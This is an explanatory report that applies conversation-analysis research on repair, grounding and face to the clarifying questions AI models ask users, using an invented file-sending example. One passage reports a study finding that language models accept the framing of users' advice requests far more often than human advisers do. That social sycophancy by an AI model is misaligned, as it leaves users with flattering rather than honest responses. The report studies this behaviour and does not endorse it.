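# Conversational repair and the social costs of AI clarifying questions

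## What is conversational repair, and where do an AI's clarifying questions fit?

Conversational repair is the set of methods people use to deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding while they talk. An AI model uses one of these methods when it asks a clarifying question, which is a question about the user's request asked before or during the work. For example, a user might type "Send Anna the March file" to a model with access to a work folder that holds two March files, a budget and a list of invoices. The model asks "Which March file?", the user replies "The budget", and the model sends it.

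Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk turn by turn, call the words "the March file" the trouble source, the stretch of talk that the repair addresses. "Which March file?" is the repair initiation, which signals a problem but doesn't fix it. The user fixes it by answering "The budget". The repair is successful because the task can now go on.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out most of this vocabulary in 1977 in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They distinguished the initiation of a repair from its outcome because the person who flags a problem is often not the one who fixes it, and because some repairs fail. In one of their transcripts, Roger asks what the others think, Ken says "Hm?" two seconds later, and Roger gives up and tells him to forget it. The repair fails in the same way when a user reads an AI's question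 "Which March file?" and closes the chat.

Schegloff and colleagues also preferred the word "repair" to "correction", since much of what people fix in conversation is not wrong. A speaker who searches for the name "Karen" and finds it has not corrected an error. Another speaker changes "the bell" to "the doorbell" mid-sentence, although nobody could have heard a mistake. People also often let real mistakes pass. When a saleswoman describes two perfumes as "which is the newest fragrances", her customer just murmurs agreement. Schegloff and colleagues concluded that anything a person says can become a trouble source. "The March file" is a good phrase for someone with one file in mind, so calling it a trouble source does not fault the user, though the user may still hear criticism in the clarifying question.

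Repair comes in four combinations, depending on who initiates it and who carries it out. "Self" is whoever produced the trouble source, and "other" is anyone else.

| Type | In the 1977 transcripts | An invented case with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-initiated self-repair | A speaker says "this year", then "I mean this quarter". | The user types "the March file, sorry, April". |
| Self-initiated other-repair | A speaker cannot recall a Mr Watts's first name; the listener supplies "Dan". | The user types "the invoice thing, whatever it's called" and the model supplies the file name. |
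| Other-initiated self-repair | Dan says that Al is here, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was." | The model asks which March file, and the user names the budget. |
| Other-initiated other-repair | A speaker says some people were "playing around"; the listener puts in "fooling around". | The user asks for the March budget, and the model replies that the only budget in the folder is April's. |

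People mostly repair their own talk, which Schegloff and colleagues attribute to a structural preference for self-repair. A clarifying question normally belongs in the third row, because the model initiates the repair and the user makes it.

That type follows a regular sequence of three turns: trouble source, initiation and solution. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the initiation as pointing both back to the turn that caused the problem and forward to the turn that should solve it. The initiation and the solution together make a side sequence, a short detour from whatever the two people were doing. In the example, the user's request goes unanswered during the detour, and "The budget" brings the conversation back to it. To solve the problem, the original speaker may repeat the words, confirm a guess, or specify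 something vague or missing. Repetition often helps in speech, where people mishear each other, but it rarely helps in a typed chat, so most solutions there specify something.

Dingemanse and colleagues recorded informal conversation among family and friends in 12 languages, including Dutch, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they counted 2,053 other-initiated repairs, about one every 1.4 minutes. The requests ranged from "Huh?" to a specific guess at the meaning. That friends and family ask each other to clarify so often suggests that being asked is not offensive in itself. However, the participants knew each other well and could see each other's faces, advantages that a user typing to a model lacks.

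Repair begins when a problem in understanding becomes apparent. It is part of a wider process that the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors called grounding, in which two people establish that they have understood each other. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) describes the standard as understanding "well enough for current purposes". *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "Yeah" before she answers "No". On their account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished the sentence. He had presented it, but Barbara still had to accept it by giving evidence that she understood. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing, hearing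 the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. Barbara had apparently understood the first part of the sentence but only heard the end. The model in the file example is in a similar position, because it has every word of the request but cannot tell which file "the March file" refers to.

### Three kinds of clarifying question

The phrase "clarifying question" covers three kinds of question, and repair theory fits some better than others. "Which March file?" is repair in the full sense. The user wrote something with two possible readings and meant one of them, and the AI asks which.

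Suppose the user also wants a covering note, and the model asks "Formal or friendly?" The user's message was clear, but the model is asking for a preference the user never stated. Repair theory partly covers such questions. Schegloff and colleagues mention, in a footnote, repair initiations that ask about something absent from the previous turn. In their example, Ben reports that some people are having a garage sale, Ellen asks "Where", and he gives the street. Dingemanse and colleagues likewise allow for solutions that supply something missing. But Ben already knew the answer when he spoke, whereas the user may have had no view on the note's tone until the model asked, and would then have to decide. Grounding concerns what a speaker meant, and here there may be no prior meaning to recover.

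A model may also check with the user before a consequential action: "This budget includes salaries, and Anna's address is outside the company. Send it?" The closest thing in human talk is the understanding check, which Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe as cumbersome but very secure. People use it where a mistake would be inconvenient, such as when they arrange to meet. In one of their recordings, Jessica tells her mother about a plan with a friend, and her mother checks whether the time is seven in the morning, when it is seven in the evening. A family friend then checks whether the day is next Thursday, which it is. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don, who is meeting Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when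 Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that his message got through.

This explains a model's check only when the model might have misunderstood the request, as Jessica's mother did. Often, though, a model asks "Send it?" when the request has only one reading. The user then gives permission and takes on some responsibility for the result, but there is no misunderstanding to repair.

A single question can belong to more than one kind. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) describes a hypothetical head of state who tells an AI assistant to prepare correspondence to a defence ministry. The head of state doesn't say whether the action is to be prepared or carried out, because the answer seems obvious to them. The assistant drafts the correspondence using the more consequential reading, and nothing in the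 exchange reveals that choice. A clarifying question would have been both a repair and a safety check. Most everyday requests are easier to classify, and classifying them matters because evidence about one kind of question doesn't automatically apply to the others. For example, users who enjoy choosing the tone of a note may still resent being asked which March file they meant.

### Face and the possible costs

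The usual starting point for explaining why someone might resent a clarifying question is face, a concept that the sociologist Erving Goffman developed in a 1955 essay. In *Interaction Ritual*, which reprints the essay, Goffman (1967) defines face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the way he acts in an encounter. People become attached to this value and feel hurt when an encounter fails to support it. They are also expected to protect other people's face, so keeping everyone's face intact becomes a condition of getting anything else done. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built the idea into a theory of polite speech. They divided face into the want to be approved of (positive face) and the want to be left unimpeded (negative face). A face-threatening act, such as a criticism or a demand, goes against one or both. Brown and Levinson assumed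 that these wants operate in every culture, but Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, reports that researchers still disagree about how much of politeness is universal. This report uses the two wants only to separate the ways a question might hurt.

One possible cost is implied blame, a threat to positive face. "Which March file?" implies that the request was unclear, which challenges the self-image of a user who takes some pride in giving clear instructions. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, apply the concept of face to what AI models write, and they count pointing out someone's factual errors as a threat to that person's face as a knowledgeable source. Across eight models and some 3,000 requests for personal advice, they found that the models accepted the framing of the request in 90% of responses, compared with 60%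 for human advisers. A clarifying question departs from that habit because it doesn't accept the request quite as given. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether users feel this difference as blame.

A clarifying question also imposes on the user, which bears on negative face. Clark and Brennan note that once someone asks a question, everyone expects an answer in the next turn, so the user has to do some work or visibly refuse. But they also argue that people try to minimise the total effort both sides spend, and that a speaker often does better to say something rough and let the listener help than to compose a perfect sentence. A user who dashes off six words and then answers a two-word question may well have done less work than if they had written a complete request. This argument is weaker for questions about preferences, where the effort lies in deciding and the user may have hoped to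 delegate the decision.

Delay is the most visible drawback of a clarifying question. Conversation analysts call the forward movement of talk progressivity, and Albert and de Ruiter describe how people suspend it when someone initiates repair and resume it once they have dealt with the problem. Between people the interruption is short. Dingemanse and colleagues found that the initiation and the solution together are on average no longer than the single turn they fix. That figure depends on both people being there. Brennan points out that how quickly two parties can exchange evidence of understanding varies with the medium, and a model working alone on a long task is close to the worst case. If it stops to ask a question just after its user has gone to lunch, a two-word answer can take an hour to arrive.

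The last cost, misplaced confidence, comes after the question and may go unnoticed. Albert and de Ruiter hold that people carry on as if they understood each other for as long as nobody signals a problem. Clark and Brennan think people also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a fitting next turn. On either view, a well-aimed question is reassuring because it shows that the model has read the request and found the unclear part, and it suggests that the rest was clear. That inference is often reasonable with a human colleague, who would probably have mentioned any other doubt at the same time. It is riskier with a model that may have settled a second ambiguity without raising it. In the file example, the user who has just answered "The budget" has little reason to wonder whether the address book contains two people called Anna.

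## Does a clarifying question go against the preference for self-repair?

The 1977 paper by Schegloff and colleagues describes two preferences, and a clarifying question fits one of them. Neither preference is a claim about what people like. The paper's "preference" for self-correction therefore doesn't imply that people dislike it when someone else points out a problem, or that every clarifying question from a model starts at a disadvantage.

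### Who gets to start a repair, and when

The argument begins with the order in which people get chances to fix a problem in what was said. The speaker has the first chance, while still talking. Ken, quoting somebody's question, gets as far as "what are you so ha-" and switches to "unhappy". The speaker has another chance in the short gap after the turn ends. A woman says that people "won't feel obligated to sell", then adds "to buy". The listener gets a chance only after that, in the next turn. When a speaker reports being stopped that morning "from selling cigarettes", a listener asks "From selling cigarettes?" and the speaker answers "From buying cigarettes." If the listener lets the problem go, the speaker can still fix it in the third turn. Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, Bea says "Mm hm", and Hannah changes "paintings" to "frames".

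Nearly all repairs start in these three turns. By the time a listener asks "Which one?", the speaker has always had two chances to start a repair and not taken them.

Listeners keep to this order by waiting. In one recording, three children are playing tag in the water, and Steven, who is "it", counts aloud and says "eleven" where seven should be. Susan waits until he reaches ten and then asks "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Listeners often wait a little past the end of the turn, and sometimes the speaker uses the silence to fix the problem before anyone asks. Schegloff and colleagues thought that ordinary turn-taking could not explain this, because people often start talking slightly before the previous speaker has finished but rarely do so when they are about to initiate a repair.

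This head start would be enough to make self-repair more common, because speakers get the first chances to fix a problem and usually do so before the listener could say anything. To show that conversation also favours self-repair when the speaker has missed those chances, Schegloff and colleagues looked at what listeners do with their turn. Listeners mostly just point out the problem. Ken says that somebody "likes that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?", Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al replies "That's better." Al obviously knew the right word, but he gave Ken another chance to say it.

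The preference for self-initiation is therefore separate from the preference for self-repair. "Which March file?" goes against self-initiation but fits self-repair, because the user supplies "The budget". Clarifying questions like this one go against the preference that has been argued for less fully. "The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation" (1977) sets out to establish the preference for self-repair, but says only that the evidence suggests a preference for self-initiation and leaves the detailed discussion for another occasion.

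Silently correcting a request goes against the preference for self-repair more than asking a clarifying question does. Suppose the user asks for the March budget, the folder holds only April's, and the model sends April's without comment. The model has both found and fixed the problem without the user's involvement. This objection applies when the model replaces what the user asked for with something the user may not want. But if the user types "Mrach" and the model opens the March folder, it has understood the request, and a human colleague would let the slip pass too.

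A clarifying question has another structural disadvantage, which is that it delays the expected response. Schegloff (1979), in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, argued that people try to keep the next turn free for whatever the last turn called for, such as an answer after a question or an acceptance after an invitation. A repair initiation takes that place, so it is "dispreferred" relative to the expected response. This disadvantage concerns progressivity rather than who makes the repair, and it applies to more than repair. When a user asks a model to send a file, "Formal or friendly?" takes the place of the expected result just as much as "Which March file?" does.

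### Why people seldom correct each other outright

Schegloff and colleagues found few cases in which a listener both flagged a problem and fixed it. Part of their explanation is that people initiate repair when they can't reply properly until they have heard or understood. Someone who understands well enough to correct a word can also reply, and usually just replies. If they correct the word anyway, the other person tends to hear it as disagreement, since the correction wasn't needed for understanding. The same reasoning plausibly extends to unnecessary clarifying questions. If the user has been editing the March budget with the model all morning, the model doesn't need to ask "Which March file?", and the user may look for another reason why it asked.

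People often soften their corrections of each other. For example, when Ben tells the others to listen to the pigeons, Bill says "Quail, I think." When Lori complains that single beds are "awfully thin", Ellen asks "You mean narrow?" Others turn the correction into a joke. Blunt corrections also occur, but a large share of them come right after someone has offered a guess. One speaker mentions trouble in the bathroom, the listener asks whether she means taking a laxative at night, and she answers "No, suppositories." Someone who offers a guess invites this kind of answer, so a user who replies "No, April" to a model's guess is responding in an ordinary way.

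The main exception is talk with children. Parents seem to correct their children more freely, and Schegloff and colleagues suggested that the same may hold for anyone who is not yet competent at something. They based this tentative suggestion on passing observation and a small amount of recorded talk.

### How long people wait before asking

The 1977 paper has no figures for how long listeners hold back. Kendrick (2015) measured this in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, using video recordings of English-speaking friends and families. The study timed 169 repair initiations and compared them with the same number of answers to yes/no questions. Answers most often came after about 300 milliseconds and repair initiations after about 700. Open requests such as "What?" were the slowest, most often at 700 to 800 milliseconds, while requests that identified a particular part of the turn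 came at around 400. Listeners do hold back, typically taking a little under half a second longer to initiate repair than to answer a question.

Outright corrections were rare, as the 1977 account predicts, making up 14 of the 222 repair initiations in the collection. But they were surprisingly quick. The 12 that could be timed mostly came after 200 to 300 milliseconds, as fast as ordinary answers. If people treated correcting someone as delicate, they should hesitate first. Kendrick concluded that this casts doubt on the idea that corrections are dispreferred, but allowed that their rarity may still reflect a bias against them. Twelve cases are not many, and most of the corrections in the collection dealt with names, numbers or mangled words. In one, Ben laughs about a woman on the "Butterworth" diet and his friend says "Butterfield". People may feel free to correct a fact like that but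 hesitate to correct an opinion.

Listeners may sometimes delay before initiating repair out of tact, but Kendrick separates the effect of a silence from the motive for it. Any silence gives the speaker a chance to fix the problem, whatever the listener's reason for staying quiet. In one recording, Rob asks "Buy some what?" and then supplies "lemonade" before anyone can answer, so he was apparently still working out what he had heard. In another, Rick tells Luke during a game of Monopoly that he has "the thing I need". Luke looks through his cards without speaking. Rick adds "Over there" and then, after more silence, "The reds". Luke's silence led Rick to repair his own words, but Luke may only have been looking for the card.

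Mertens and De Ruiter (2021), in *Cognitive and social delays in the initiation of conversational repair*, tried to separate these causes using 456 repair initiations. People started later when the trouble source was short or had little context, which suggests that they needed time to think. They also started later when the initiation was more face-threatening. This is good evidence that social considerations affect how people ask, but weaker evidence about how the question feels to the person who gets it, since people can hesitate over a question that the other person wouldn't have minded.

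### From a structural bias to a feeling

In a footnote, Schegloff and colleagues say they use "preference" to refer "not to motivations of the participants" but to how turns and sequences are organised. A dispreferred action is one that people tend to delay or preface with something else. A refusal can be dispreferred even when the speaker wants to refuse, so someone who is delighted to turn down an invitation may still pause and offer an excuse first.

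The bias towards self-repair could also arise even if nobody minded being asked to clarify. The speaker is already talking when the problem comes up and knows best what they meant to say, so it is efficient to let them try to fix it first.

So the theory needs another premise to predict that a clarifying question hurts. The most natural one is that people take the question as a sign that they failed at something they should have managed on their own. Two remarks in the 1977 paper lend this some support. In discussing children, the paper describes being able to monitor and correct oneself as a condition of competence, which implies that a person who needs prompting has fallen short. It also notes that people regularly use other-initiated repair, and understand it, as a lead-in to disagreement. Neither remark shows that people take an ordinary "Which one?" as a sign of failure, let alone when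 a machine asks it.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Schegloff and colleagues contrast correction, which they call highly constrained, with other-initiated repair, which people may use without restriction as long as they do it in the next turn. Kendrick adds three cases in which a listener initiates repair after someone else has started saying the next thing. Each time, that person stops and lets the listener ask, without competing for the turn. People give repair priority over their own talk, which would be odd if they generally regarded it as an affront. But people could accept a question as legitimate and still be stung by it, so settling the matter requires asking or observing those who receive such questions.

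### What changes in typed chat

All of this research concerns spoken conversation. Chat changes the order in which the user and the model get chances to repair a misunderstanding, in ways that partly favour the model's question and partly count against it.

In chat, users have their early chances at self-repair in private, before they send the message. A listener hears "so ha- er unhappy", but a model receives only the text that remains after the user deletes the first attempt. Meredith (2014), in *Chatting Online*, compared chat logs and screen recordings of friends talking on Facebook. The repairs they made while typing dealt with the same sorts of problem as self-repair in speech, but the recipient never saw them. The repairs visible in the chat tended to be corrections.

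Hidden repairs are common. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) had 57 pairs of Dutch speakers guide each other through mazes by typed chat. They estimate that 39% of messages in the first six mazes and 34% in the last six contained a deletion. For 33 of the pairs, the chat program made some of these deletions visible. If a player typed "four down" and changed it to "three down", the partner would see something like "four or uh three down". These pairs were more likely to settle on precise row-and-column descriptions, but they also sent more messages and solved fewer mazes. One explanation Mills and Redeker consider is that the visible slips alerted partners to real confusion about how to count. Another is that the slips, many of them typos, made the sender look less able than they were.

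A model that sees only the finished message misses anything useful that the user deleted while drafting. A user might type "the March budget file" and then delete "budget" as unnecessary, even though that word would have answered the model's question. But the user has also had as much time as they wanted to find the problem, and pressing send signals that the message is ready. A question that comes afterwards doesn't cut short any chance to self-repair, so it goes against the preference for self-initiation less than an early "What?" would in speech. It may not feel better, though, because someone who has rewritten a message three times may be more annoyed by a question than someone who wrote it quickly.

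Chat also removes the warning that a listener gives before asking. If a model waits 700 milliseconds, the user will see a system processing a request, not a puzzled listener. The model can't raise its eyebrows either. In one of Kendrick's recordings, a listener's raised eyebrows were enough to make Heather replace the place name "Merrow" with the better-known "Guildford" before anyone asked her to. A user may notice the ambiguity on their own and send a second message, but the first sign of trouble they get from the model is usually the question itself.

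### Correcting the model after it has answered

If the model doesn't ask, the user can still correct a misunderstanding later. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes third-position repair, in which a speaker sees from the reply that the listener has misunderstood, and corrects it. Hannah's "frames" also came in the third turn, but she was fixing her own slip, not a misunderstanding by Bea. In Schegloff's example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks an engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters, and she says "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The full form has up to four parts, nearly always in the same order: an opening word such as "No", an acceptance of what the other person said (mainly when they have apologised or made an excuse), a rejection of the wrong reading, and the repair itself, often beginning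 with "I mean".

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, a 2026 paper on repair with language models, classes this as self-initiated self-repair. Judged only by the two preferences, guessing is therefore better than asking a clarifying question. Showing the user a guess and letting them correct it fits both preferences, while asking fits only one.

The drawback of third-position repair is that the misunderstanding has already happened. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) argues that this kind of repair is valuable because the speaker can step in before further action is based on the misunderstanding. If the model has only answered a question or drafted a note, the user can just say "No, the other one," but that works badly once the model has emailed the invoices to Anna.

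To make this kind of repair, the user also has to notice the problem. According to Schegloff, a speaker must see both that the reply rests on a misunderstanding and what that misunderstanding is. A user could spot a mistake from the reply "I've sent Anna the March invoices", but not from "Done". In one of Schegloff's examples, from a radio call-in show during the Vietnam War, the host and a caller argue about whether American forces are "there" under the United Nations. The host means Vietnam and the caller means Korea, but neither realises this. By the end they are close to shouting, and the host tells the caller to check his facts. The caller does so, rings back with a page reference to the *World Almanac*, and they finally work out what happened. Schegloff points out that they had this second conversation only because the radio format happened to allow it, and that in ordinary life they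 might never have spoken again.

A speaker who notices a misunderstanding may still choose not to correct it. In one example, Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband, Bud, had gone golfing. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she isn't allowed to go boating or play golf. Betty says "Awww" and then asks about Bud again as if for the first time. A user can do the same with a model by rephrasing a request without saying that the model misunderstood it. The transcript then contains no correction such as "No, I mean", so the model has little evidence that it made a mistake.

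Sometimes the listener catches the error instead. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair, and found only a few cases. In one, an official calls the manager of a truck yard, greets the person who answers as Phil, and asks about requests for trucks. A boy has answered, also called Phil, and he says "Oh you want my daddy." A model could catch its error in the same way if it had sent the invoices and the user then wrote "Tell her the salary figures are final."

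Schegloff limits his account to conversation and warns that repair may work differently in other kinds of talk, citing research that found no third-position repair in job interviews. Users have less to lose by correcting a model than a candidate has by correcting an employer, so they may well do it more readily, but we can't tell from his account how often they will.

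## Why can a request for clarification sound like criticism?

A clarifying question can sound like criticism because the person who receives it has to work out why the other party asked, and some of the possible reasons are unflattering. They may think the other party is blaming them for being unclear, objecting to what they said, or asking them to defend it, although nothing in the structure of repair makes the question an insult. Conversation analysts have studied these interpretations separately, mostly in recordings of people talking to each other. The theory of face provides a general reason why all of them might hurt. A simpler explanation is that people mind being interrupted.

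### Blame

When a listener doesn't understand, either party could be at fault, because people expect listeners to pay attention and speakers to choose words that suit the listener. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015) describes a family meal at which someone says that Phillips got "knee-walking drunk" at a reception. The mother asks "Who?" and the speaker says "Phillips" again. Repeating the name treats the problem as one of hearing. Saying "Phillips, from your old office" would have conceded that the name alone was not enough for her.

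Robinson (2006) argued that initiating repair tends to suggest that the original speaker caused the problem, because it hands the problem back to them. Robinson used the term "trouble responsibility" for whose fault the problem appears to be. A listener can present the fault as their own by asking "Sorry?" instead of "What?" Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014) give a Dutch example in *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages*. Jan is adjusting recording equipment in a hair salon when Anne, a hairdresser, asks whether she can walk through. Jan says "Sorry?", taking the blame for missing the question, so Anne has no reason to change it and repeats it word for word.

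Dingemanse and colleagues extend the idea to other ways of asking. "Huh?" leaves open whose fault the problem is, but it implies that the speaker should find and fix it. "Who?" is more helpful because it identifies the missing piece, but it can also suggest that the speaker misjudged what the listener knew. "Which March file?" is similar. It points to the exact words that were unclear, which makes the user's next step easy but also makes the fault easier to see. This may explain an earlier finding, cited by Dingemanse and colleagues, that Korean speakers sometimes choose a vague form over a specific one to be polite.

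In speech, a listener who asks for clarification can blame noise or a moment's inattention. Dingemanse and colleagues cite research on Norwegian in which people often first treated a problem of understanding, or even of accepting what someone had said, as a problem of hearing. A model in a typed chat has received every word, so it can't plausibly claim to have misheard. Either the user wrote something unclear or the model failed to understand something clear, and a user who thinks the message was clear will be annoyed by the suggestion that it wasn't.

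It is uncertain how much blame people hear in an ordinary question. If "What?" regularly sounded like an accusation, friends should often apologise when they ask it, but they seldom do. Dingemanse and colleagues report that one collection of 1,300 English repair initiations contained only 30 apology-based forms, 23 of them from institutional settings such as medical visits or business calls. They found no such forms in their recordings of informal talk in six languages, including Russian, Lao and Icelandic. Friends may not hear any blame, or they may hear it and trust each other enough to ignore it. Dingemanse and colleagues expect apologetic forms to be more common where people differ in status. If so, the evidence from friends may understate the risk that a model's question will sound like criticism, since a model takes instructions from its user.

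An apology doesn't always settle who is at fault, either. *Apologies made at the Leveson Inquiry* examines politicians' evidence to a British public inquiry into the press in 2011 and 2012. When the politician Vince Cable loses his place in the documents, he says "I'm sorry" and asks for a second to catch up. The inquiry's lawyer also replies "I'm sorry". Of the 15 apologies in the study that came with a request for clarification, three received an apology in return. If the first apology had put all the blame on the person asking, the other person would have had nothing to apologise for. Even if they apologised only out of habit, they did not treat the matter as closed.

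A speaker can also accept blame for a problem and then shift it to the other person in the same turn. In one of Robinson's recordings, a speaker apologises, says that they can't hear, and then tells the other person to speak up. A model does the same when it writes "Sorry, I'm not sure which file you mean. Please be more specific", because the request to be more specific puts the blame back on the user.

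### Objections in the form of a question

A listener may hear and understand every word and still ask "What?" because the turn seems out of place. Drew (1997), in *'Open' class repair initiators in response to sequential sources of troubles*, studied these open requests in recorded telephone calls. They came up particularly after an apparently abrupt change of topic, or after a reply that didn't seem to fit what the other person had just said or that failed to support them. Drew concluded that this kind of trouble merges into questions of whether the speakers are on the same side, and so into conflict.

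For example, a user and a model might be discussing the tone of the covering note for a file when the user types "Anna left in January, didn't she?" The model replies "Can you clarify?" The sentence is clear, so the user has to guess what was wrong with it. They may conclude that the model has lost track of the conversation, or that they shouldn't have raised the subject. If the model had asked "Are you asking whether Anna should still get the file?", the user would have known that it understood the words and was unsure only how they related to the task.

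Repair can also come before a disagreement. Schegloff (1997), in *Practices and Actions*, lists doubt, challenge and rejection among the things people do by initiating repair, and warns analysts not to assume a given form always performs the same action. Kendrick found cases of repair before disagreement in recordings of British and American conversation. In one, James says of an absent housemate, "It was much easier with him." Kerry says "What", James repeats himself more fully, and Kerry answers "Yeah but he just breaks out into song." James took Kerry's "What" as a real question, and perhaps it was, but it also delayed a disagreement.

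Sometimes the first speaker sees the disagreement coming. Kelly complains to Heather that they have only a week left of the university term. Heather asks "A week till what". Kelly answers "We finish", then adds "isn't it" and changes the week to ten days. She has already weakened her claim when Heather disagrees and says that they are only in week six.

In other cases the speaker doesn't treat the turn as a request for clarification. Kelly asks Heather to come and work with her on campus on Saturday, and Heather says "What, on Saturday?" If this were only a question, "Yes" would answer it, but Kelly says "I think you should" and promises that it will be fun. She has heard reluctance, and Heather does then avoid the invitation by suggesting she might be there on Sunday. In another recording, Charlotte calls an office building a nice place to work and Liz responds "What, the concrete jungle".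 Charlotte defends her opinion instead of confirming or correcting this description, saying the building is quite pretty and has reeds.

Kendrick separates real repair from imitations like these by looking at the reply. A turn counts as a possible repair initiation, whatever else it does, if the first speaker responds with a repair, but not if the first speaker only defends, persuades or laughs. Researchers can apply the same test to chat logs. A user who answers "The March budget?" with "Yes" has treated the question as a check, while one who answers "Anna needs it for the audit" has treated it as an objection. The test shows how the user took the question, which may not be how the model's designers intended it.

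Kendrick also explains why people disagree in this roundabout way. A question that might be innocent lets both sides avoid an open dispute, and it can seem innocent only because most such questions are. A reviewer of the paper objected that these turns do initiate repair, because they address a problem of acceptability, in which the listener understands the statement but can't accept it. Kendrick replied that if people regularly understood these questions as disagreement, the questions would expose the dispute and stop being useful. The argument implies that users will give a model's question the benefit of the doubt if its earlier questions were mostly sincere, but may not if refusals often followed them.

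Users have some reason to associate models with disapproval. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the responses. A refusal can place responsibility on the model by citing its inability, on an outside authority by citing the model's rules, or on the user by calling the request wrong. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons, and their refusals were generally explicit and strongly judgemental. The study covered only refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't show how users hear clarifying questions. But someone who has received a refusal like this could easily take "What do you need this for?" as the start of another.

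Users also have fewer clues than listeners do. Kendrick describes a loud, high-pitched "WHAT" that people use to show surprise or disbelief, or to protest an accusation. In one example, Hanna reports that a friend wants to finish his degree within two years, and Molly turns her head sharply, frowns, and says "WHAT" this way. Hanna only nods, because she can tell that Molly heard her. A typed "What?" has no pitch or frown, so the user must rely on the words and context.

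A request for clarification may also express sympathy. Jamie puts two books on the table and says he has to read them before a class the next morning. Will asks, "What, all the book? That whole book?" He is checking what Jamie means, but he also sympathizes by making the task sound impossible. Jamie laughs and says it's both books. If a model asks "All twelve reports by tomorrow?", the user might hear similar sympathy or a complaint about the workload.

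### Demands for a justification

When an assistant asks "Which March file?", it assumes that the user is allowed to send a file to Anna. Asking "Why are you sending it to Anna?" opens that decision to discussion. Kendrick found that people often asked "why?", but Kendrick didn't count it as repair because it asks for an account: a reason or justification for something the other person said or did.

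Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, argue that a person who asks "Why did you do that?" admits to lacking some information but also claims to know enough to find the action odd. The asker may really not know the answer, but nobody asks for the reason behind something that makes obvious sense. The question therefore conveys that the action was inappropriate or unwarranted, and people often use it when they complain, criticise or blame.

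People seem to be aware that asking someone to account for what they said or did can sound critical. In *Preference organization of sequence-initiating actions*, Robinson and Bolden (2010) found that speakers in English and Russian recordings systematically hold back requests for an account when these would criticize the other person. A speaker who asks without holding back sounds even more hostile. But Robinson and Bolden also found that some requests for an account were supportive, and speakers typically didn't hold those back. If a friend says "I can't face going in tomorrow", asking "Why, what's happened?" shows concern.

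A model can have good reasons to ask why. Suppose the user writes "Anna mustn't see the second tab" and the model asks "Why not? If it's because of the salaries, they're on the third tab too." The question accepts the user's aim and helps with it. By contrast, "Why does Anna need the budget?" questions the aim, and the user may not think the model is entitled to an answer. *The use of why questions in child and adolescent mental health assessments* supports this distinction in a very different setting. Children usually gave a reason when the question came at the right point in the conversation, related to something they had just said, and was about something suitable for them to explain. They rarely did when any of these conditions was missing. The question about the second tab meets all three.

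Questions that don't use the word "why" can also make people justify themselves. Robinson (2013), in *Epistemics, action formation, and other-initiation of repair*, examines partial repeats, in which a listener repeats part of what the speaker said as a question. If the listener may not know the term, the speaker can explain it. If both plainly know it, an explanation would be pointless, so the speaker looks for another reason for the question and tends to offer a justification. For example, a user asks a model to write a short script in Perl, an old programming language, and the model replies "Perl?" The user knows the model doesn't need Perl explained, so they defend their choice by replying "All our other scripts are in Perl," even though the question may not have been intended as a challenge.

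A repeat can also lead into a refusal. Schegloff's *On integrity in inquiry* analyses a video of a family dinner at which Virginia begs her mother for a dress from the family's shop. Her mother says "Dress?" and Virginia replies "You know that one". Her mother does know, because they have argued about it before. She furrows her brow before she says "Dress?", and goes straight from the word to telling Virginia that she has enough summer dresses. Virginia answers as if her mother had asked which dress, but also points out that her mother didn't need to ask.

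### Face and the weight of a question

Brown and Levinson's concept of face helps explain why a clarifying question can hurt. Every such question threatens negative face, the wish not to be imposed on, but it threatens positive face, the wish to be approved of, only if it also implies a fault, such as poor wording or bad judgement. "Formal or friendly?" only imposes on the user, while "Why are you sending this to Anna?" also implies bad judgement.

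Brown and Levinson also proposed a formula for how serious a face-threatening act is:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is the weight of the act. D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. For acts that threaten positive face, R depends on how far the act departs from the way the hearer wants to be seen. Each value lies on a short scale starting at 1. The heavier the act, the more carefully the speaker is supposed to word it, and the speaker may decide against a very heavy act.

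When a model asks a question, the model is the speaker and the user is the hearer. The figures below are invented ratings, from 1 to 5, for a user who doesn't know the model well but can give it orders.

| Question | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which March file?" | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| "Why are you sending Anna the salaries?" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

The relationship is the same in both rows, so the difference comes only from R. The user can answer the first question with one word, and it implies, at worst, that they left a word out. The second asks for an explanation and implies that they may be careless with confidential data. By the same formula, "Which March file?" weighs less when a manager asks it, since the user has little power over a manager. A manager can ask bluntly where a new assistant would apologise first, and under the formula the model is in the new assistant's position.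 This assumes that distance and power apply between a person and a machine, which is a separate question.

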